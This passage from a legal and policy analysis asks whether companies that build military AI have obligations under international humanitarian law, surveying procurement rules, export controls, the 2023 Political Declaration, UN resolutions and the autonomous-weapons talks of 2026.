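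The dispute over competence is about whether the EU or its member states should regulate suppliers. A government could insist on its own powers over defence and still impose strict duties on its arms industry.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, also excluded defence entirely from its 2024 convention on AI. Its statute already excludes national defence from its work, so this exclusion is weak evidence about suppliers' obligations. The convention lets states exempt national security activities only if those activities are still consistent with international law.

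A state must not use an unlawful system, whoever designed it. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn states against leaving compliance to industry. A well-designed system can still contribute to a violation if soldiers use it in conditions it was not built for. Companies may also lack knowledge of humanitarian law. Bruun and Goussac found few references to it on the websites and recruitment pages of firms including Palantir, Anduril, Helsing and Anthropic. They want states to demand relevant information in contracts and to keep the ability to test suppliers' claims independently. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute where both work, describes procurement as a way for states to carry out their legal obligations, if they deliberately organise it for that purpose.

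Sari and Evans largely accept this division of responsibility, which makes their objection hard to dismiss. They leave the interpretation of humanitarian law to the government, but complain that it hasn't told companies what it needs. The British defence ministry's main directive on AI has a section on ethics and law, with almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. In it, the ministry tells developers to get their own legal advice, but most British AI companies are small and many have no lawyers. The state's duty not to use an unlawful system protects civilians only if the state discovers the problem, and it may miss the problem if it sees the product late and understands it less well than the seller does.

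### Funding, exports and prosecutions

Other laws do bind suppliers, though each applies only in certain circumstances. The rules of the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research and development, reach furthest into design. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design IV* (2026), the fund cannot support lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over the selection and engagement of human targets, and projects must comply with international law. In the Future Combat Air System, a European fighter programme whose aircraft has since failed, companies needed formal legal approval before settling major design choices, such as how much autonomy to allow. States can evidently impose legal requirements at the design stage when they are paying. A company that relies on private investors can avoid the fund's conditions, and Besliu reports that no EU institution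 has authority to track funded systems after a project ends.

Export controls apply regardless of who paid for development. A company may need a licence to export military AI from the UK, and Sari and Evans explain that the government must refuse one if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the product to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian law. EU members apply a similar test under their common position on arms exports. These tests give companies a commercial reason to consider the law early. But the government has the duty to assess the risk, while the exporter's duty is not to export without a licence. A sale to the armed forces of the company's own country needs no export licence.

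Governments can also make exceptions. In September 2024 the British government found a clear risk that Israel might use British equipment in serious violations in Gaza, and suspended about 30 licences. It exempted the F-35 parts at issue in *Al-Haq*, arguing that stopping their supply would endanger international security.

Prosecutors can act after the harm. In the Swedish case against the two Lundin executives, they also asked the court to fine the company and confiscate profits from it. In France, investigators charged the cement company Lafarge itself with complicity in crimes against humanity over its Syrian subsidiary's payments to armed groups, including Islamic State. The Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, upheld that charge in January 2024. It had ruled in 2021 that an accomplice need not share the perpetrators' aims, as long as it knows they are committing or about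 to commit such crimes.

The French charge is compatible with the narrow claim, because French law, not humanitarian law, makes the company liable. But it shows that a state can hold a company criminally responsible for its part in international crimes without first deciding whether international law binds companies. The charge is less relevant to AI design, because prosecutors accuse both firms of helping particular forces in a war already under way, whereas a developer who carelessly trains a targeting program in peacetime usually knows of no crime to be complicit in.

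## Declarations, votes and negotiations between states

Contracts and national laws show how individual governments treat their own suppliers. States have also made joint statements about military AI, voted on UN resolutions and started work on an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Because states make humanitarian law, a joint statement on whether companies have duties under it would be stronger evidence than any one government's procurement rules.

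### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States led the drafting of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The first version, which the U.S. Department of State published in February 2023, said that the use of AI in armed conflict must accord with "applicable international humanitarian law". The final version, from November, replaced that phrase with "States' obligations under international humanitarian law".

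The change that seems to narrow the sentence to states probably had little to do with companies. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note that the *American Journal of International Law* published just before the final version came out, quotes a description of the February practices that already mentioned "States' obligations under international law". The November text also requires military AI to comply with "applicable international law", without saying whose obligations it means. Steene and Jenks (2023), in a commentary with the same title as the Declaration, say the text uses the word "applicable" because states have joined different treaties. Of the two, only Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the Declaration. Jenks is a legal adviser to the US Army.

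According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, the February version of the declaration asked states to discuss how to apply its practices to "their exports of military AI capabilities". The final version doesn't mention exports, a less noticed change that may matter more to suppliers.

Thirty-two states had endorsed the Declaration when Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November 2023. Wang, in the *South China Morning Post*, put the number at 45 later that month and noted that China was not among them. By March 2024 the number had risen to 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

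### The ten measures

Every measure begins with the words "States should". States should make their armed forces adopt the principles (A), have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems (C), ensure that staff take appropriate care (E), and train users well enough that they don't simply trust the machine (G). They should also minimize unintended bias (D) and have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a system that misbehaves (J). The other four measures reach furthest into work that a supplier usually does:

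- Measure B asks for steps such as legal reviews to ensure that forces use AI consistently with international law. Steene and Jenks also mention training and the reporting of violations, and cite Directive 2311.01, which extends both to accompanying contractors.
- Measure F asks that defence personnel be able to audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system. Steene and Jenks add that it gives no such access to anyone outside the defence establishment.
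- Measure H asks for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for engineering that serves them.
- Measure I asks for rigorous testing over a system's whole life. If a system keeps learning, states should check that its critical safety features have not degraded.

If a government had applied measures F and I to the program that undercounted civilians in the earlier example, its staff could have inspected the data on civilian movements and tested the forecasts before any strike. But a ministry normally needs a contract that allows it to inspect a private company's data. The measures would therefore create work for the supplier, but they would not give it a duty of its own under humanitarian law.

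Measure H is hard to apply to general-purpose language models, which developers build for almost any task. It is also in tension with the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy, although the Pentagon could argue that it defines the uses when it builds a model into a particular system.

### What the Declaration's silence proves

The Declaration names no company or contractor. Steene and Jenks do not explain why or discuss suppliers in their commentary. They stress that the Declaration is not legally binding and does not change existing obligations or add new ones. Only states can endorse it, so one would expect it to list what states should do, whatever its drafters thought about companies.

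The Declaration's silence on companies doesn't show that they have no obligations under humanitarian law. It doesn't mention armed groups either, and humanitarian law certainly binds them.

Still, states can address companies in a non-binding text when they want to, as they did in the Montreux Document. They did so more vaguely in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, where 57 governments, including the United States and China, called on "all stakeholders to take their responsibility" for international security in accordance with international law. Leaving companies out of the Declaration was therefore a choice, but most likely because the text was meant as guidance for armed forces, so the omission is weak evidence of what the endorsing states believe the law to be.

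### Resolution 79/239 and its successor

The UN General Assembly has a far larger membership than the Declaration. Its resolution 79/239 on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), affirms that international law, including humanitarian law, "applies to matters governed by it" at every stage of the life cycle of military AI. The stages it lists include design, development, testing, sale and procurement.

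Companies do much of the work at those stages, but the resolution does not extend humanitarian law to them. The words "matters governed by it" mean that the law applies only where it already applied, which leaves open whether it governs a company's sale of a model to an army. A government that holds the narrow claim and one that agrees with the ICRC's 2006 brochure could both vote for this sentence.

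Elsewhere the resolution treats the private sector as a source of help. It acknowledges that companies contribute to states' understanding of the subject, encourages states to include them in discussions, and asks the Secretary-General to invite industry's views. It refers to the need for states to implement safeguards, such as human judgment and control over the use of force, consistent with "their respective obligations".

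The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to its voting record. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reported that Russia and North Korea were the two states that voted against it in committee. The United States was one of the draft's sponsors.

The United States changed sides a year later on the follow-up, resolution 80/58, which passed by 167 votes to 5 according to the United Nations record. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, lists the five opponents in committee as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects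 this to technology executives' complaints that even mild international controls threaten their work. That may be right, but a state can object to global controls without taking a view on whether companies already have duties.

India voted for the 2025 resolution but abstained on two of its paragraphs because it holds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and does not accept obligations under human rights law there (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India’s Explanations of Vote*, 2025). The explanation doesn't mention companies, but India's position could affect them because campaigners mostly rely on human rights standards to say what suppliers should do.

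Resolution 80/58 also led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed ideas ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed anything binding, and participants agreed only that more talks would be useful. Klare's account mentions no proposal to impose duties on companies.

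### What states have said about industry

Governments submitted their views on military AI under Resolution 79/239, and the Secretary-General published them in a 2025 report. Bruun and Goussac write that several states used their submissions to support making military AI "responsible by design". They also trace this approach to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body set up through the REAIM summits. Many states now agree that early choices, such as which training data to use and how a system classifies objects, affect whether a force can later use the system lawfully.

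That is a change of emphasis, since companies usually make these choices. But states can agree that a supplier's decision has legal consequences without agreeing that the supplier has a legal duty. Bruun and Goussac find that the agenda has so far left industry's responsibilities "undefined".

The REAIM summits have not settled the matter either. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed "Pathways to Action", but the United States and China did not. Bruun and Goussac cite the document for the idea of conducting legal reviews and risk assessments while a system is still being designed. This would help with the late reviews that Sari and Evans complain about, but a legal review is the state's own check and requires only information and access from the supplier.

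### The talks on autonomous weapons

States could create new duties by treaty. Among military uses of AI, they have come closest to trying this with autonomous weapons. An expert group has discussed these weapons since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular types of weapon. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

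The United States preferred statements on how existing law applies. In 2023, with the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea, it proposed draft articles on subjects such as distinction, proportionality and accountability. It described the group's task as "developing guidance for States".

In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The convention's review conference in November was to decide what to do with it. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), nearly 100 countries supported talks on a legally binding ban, but the 128 participants agreed to spend two years drafting an "instrument".

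Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording became weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday, the proposal had become a "framework protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. the conference had a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold supports a treaty and calls the result a setback. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reported that American and Russian opposition had left it unclear whether future measures would be binding.

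In Løvold's account, the delegations fought over whether to bind states and how firmly, and neither side raised duties for companies. Under one version of the draft, the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Such an instrument would leave companies' legal position unchanged.

A stronger treaty could reach suppliers without binding them directly. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines forbids states to develop or produce them, and Article 9 requires each state to prevent and punish the same conduct by people under its jurisdiction. If states adopted similar rules for some autonomous weapons, an engineer who built a forbidden weapon could go to prison under national law. This would still be consistent with the view that humanitarian law itself places these obligations only on states.

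The ICRC also wants binding rules. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that existing law already prohibits the development, as well as the use, of certain types of autonomous weapon. If so, the law restricts weapon design somewhat more than Article 36 suggested, at least for states. The ICRC places the duty to respect humanitarian law on the parties to a conflict, and says that human commanders and combatants must fulfil the rules on attacks. It adds that clearer rules would help "developers and users" comply with their legal obligations, but that phrase leaves open whether a private developer's obligations come from international or national law.

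### The business and human rights treaty

States have debated legal obligations for companies most directly outside talks on military AI. In 2014 the UN Human Rights Council voted by 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start work on a treaty on business and human rights. Ecuador and South Africa proposed the resolution, and China, India and Russia voted for it. The United States and the Council's EU members voted against it, partly because they thought a treaty would undermine the UN Guiding Principles.

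In 2017 Ecuador, which chaired the talks, circulated a paper that included obligations for companies themselves. The first full draft, a year later, dropped them and required states to regulate companies through national law. Later drafts kept that structure. The 2021 draft would have required states to make companies operating in conflict-affected areas carry out extra human rights checks. Governments were still negotiating in late 2025.

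These talks concern human rights, and nothing in the drafts is specific to military AI. The talks do show that states have considered direct duties on companies and moved away from them, which supports the narrow claim as a description of what governments prefer. But governments may still think international law can bind a company, and the 2017 paper suggests that at least one of them did.

### The argument over "lawful by design"

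If states want AI that is "lawful by design" but mostly don't want to bind its designers, they need another way to get it. According to Bruun and Goussac, "lawful by design" could mean writing legal rules into the software, reviewing a system's legality during design, or holding companies to certain standards, as a recent initiative by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research does. Designers also choose the threshold at which a program counts something as a target. If they set it too low, the program will flag more civilians.

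Bruun and Goussac accept all this, but they fear that a ministry told that a product is lawful by design may trust the supplier's word and do less checking itself. They want states to turn their legal obligations into practical guidance for industry, and to make sure that the idea of lawfulness by design doesn't "dilute" compliance with humanitarian law. In one heading they write that the law applies to states, "not industry", but in the text below it they make the more defensible claim that it applies "primarily" to states.

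PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and the campaign group Privacy International ask much more of suppliers. PAX's *When algorithms go to war* calls on companies to check that their products don't contribute to human rights violations, and to stop supplying AI for the use of force until binding international rules and effective safeguards are in place. PAX also wants investors to demand similar guarantees. Yet it says states bear "the primary responsibility" for making and enforcing the rules, and it asks them to adopt binding ones. Its demands on companies do not depend on humanitarian law binding companies directly.

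The two positions are compatible on who is responsible for an attack, because a duty on the supplier would not cancel the state's. The content of the supplier's duty determines whether it would encourage the over-reliance that Bruun and Goussac fear. In the case of the program with faulty data on civilians, a law that required the company to disclose known faults, document its data and let the ministry test the forecasts would make independent checking easier. Bruun and Goussac already want contracts to require such disclosure. A law that required the company to certify that strikes based on the program would be proportionate would instead encourage over-reliance, because the company can't know the military advantage of a future strike and a busy ministry might accept the certificate anyway. PAX's demand for human rights checks is closer to the first kind of duty, provided that the ministry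 can see the results.

The main disagreement is over whether companies should supply this technology now. Bruun and Goussac want states and industry to work together more carefully, while PAX wants companies to stop selling AI for the use of force until there are rules. Governments could also impose such a stop. In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane argues that when a state's use of AI violates humanitarian law, other states may suspend transfers of the weapons and restrict access to the digital infrastructure behind them. Zigane finds states reluctant to do this, partly because of alliances and the money in the arms trade. After the November conference, a company that followed PAX's advice would have to wait until at least 2028, and possibly much longer, while its competitors kept selling.
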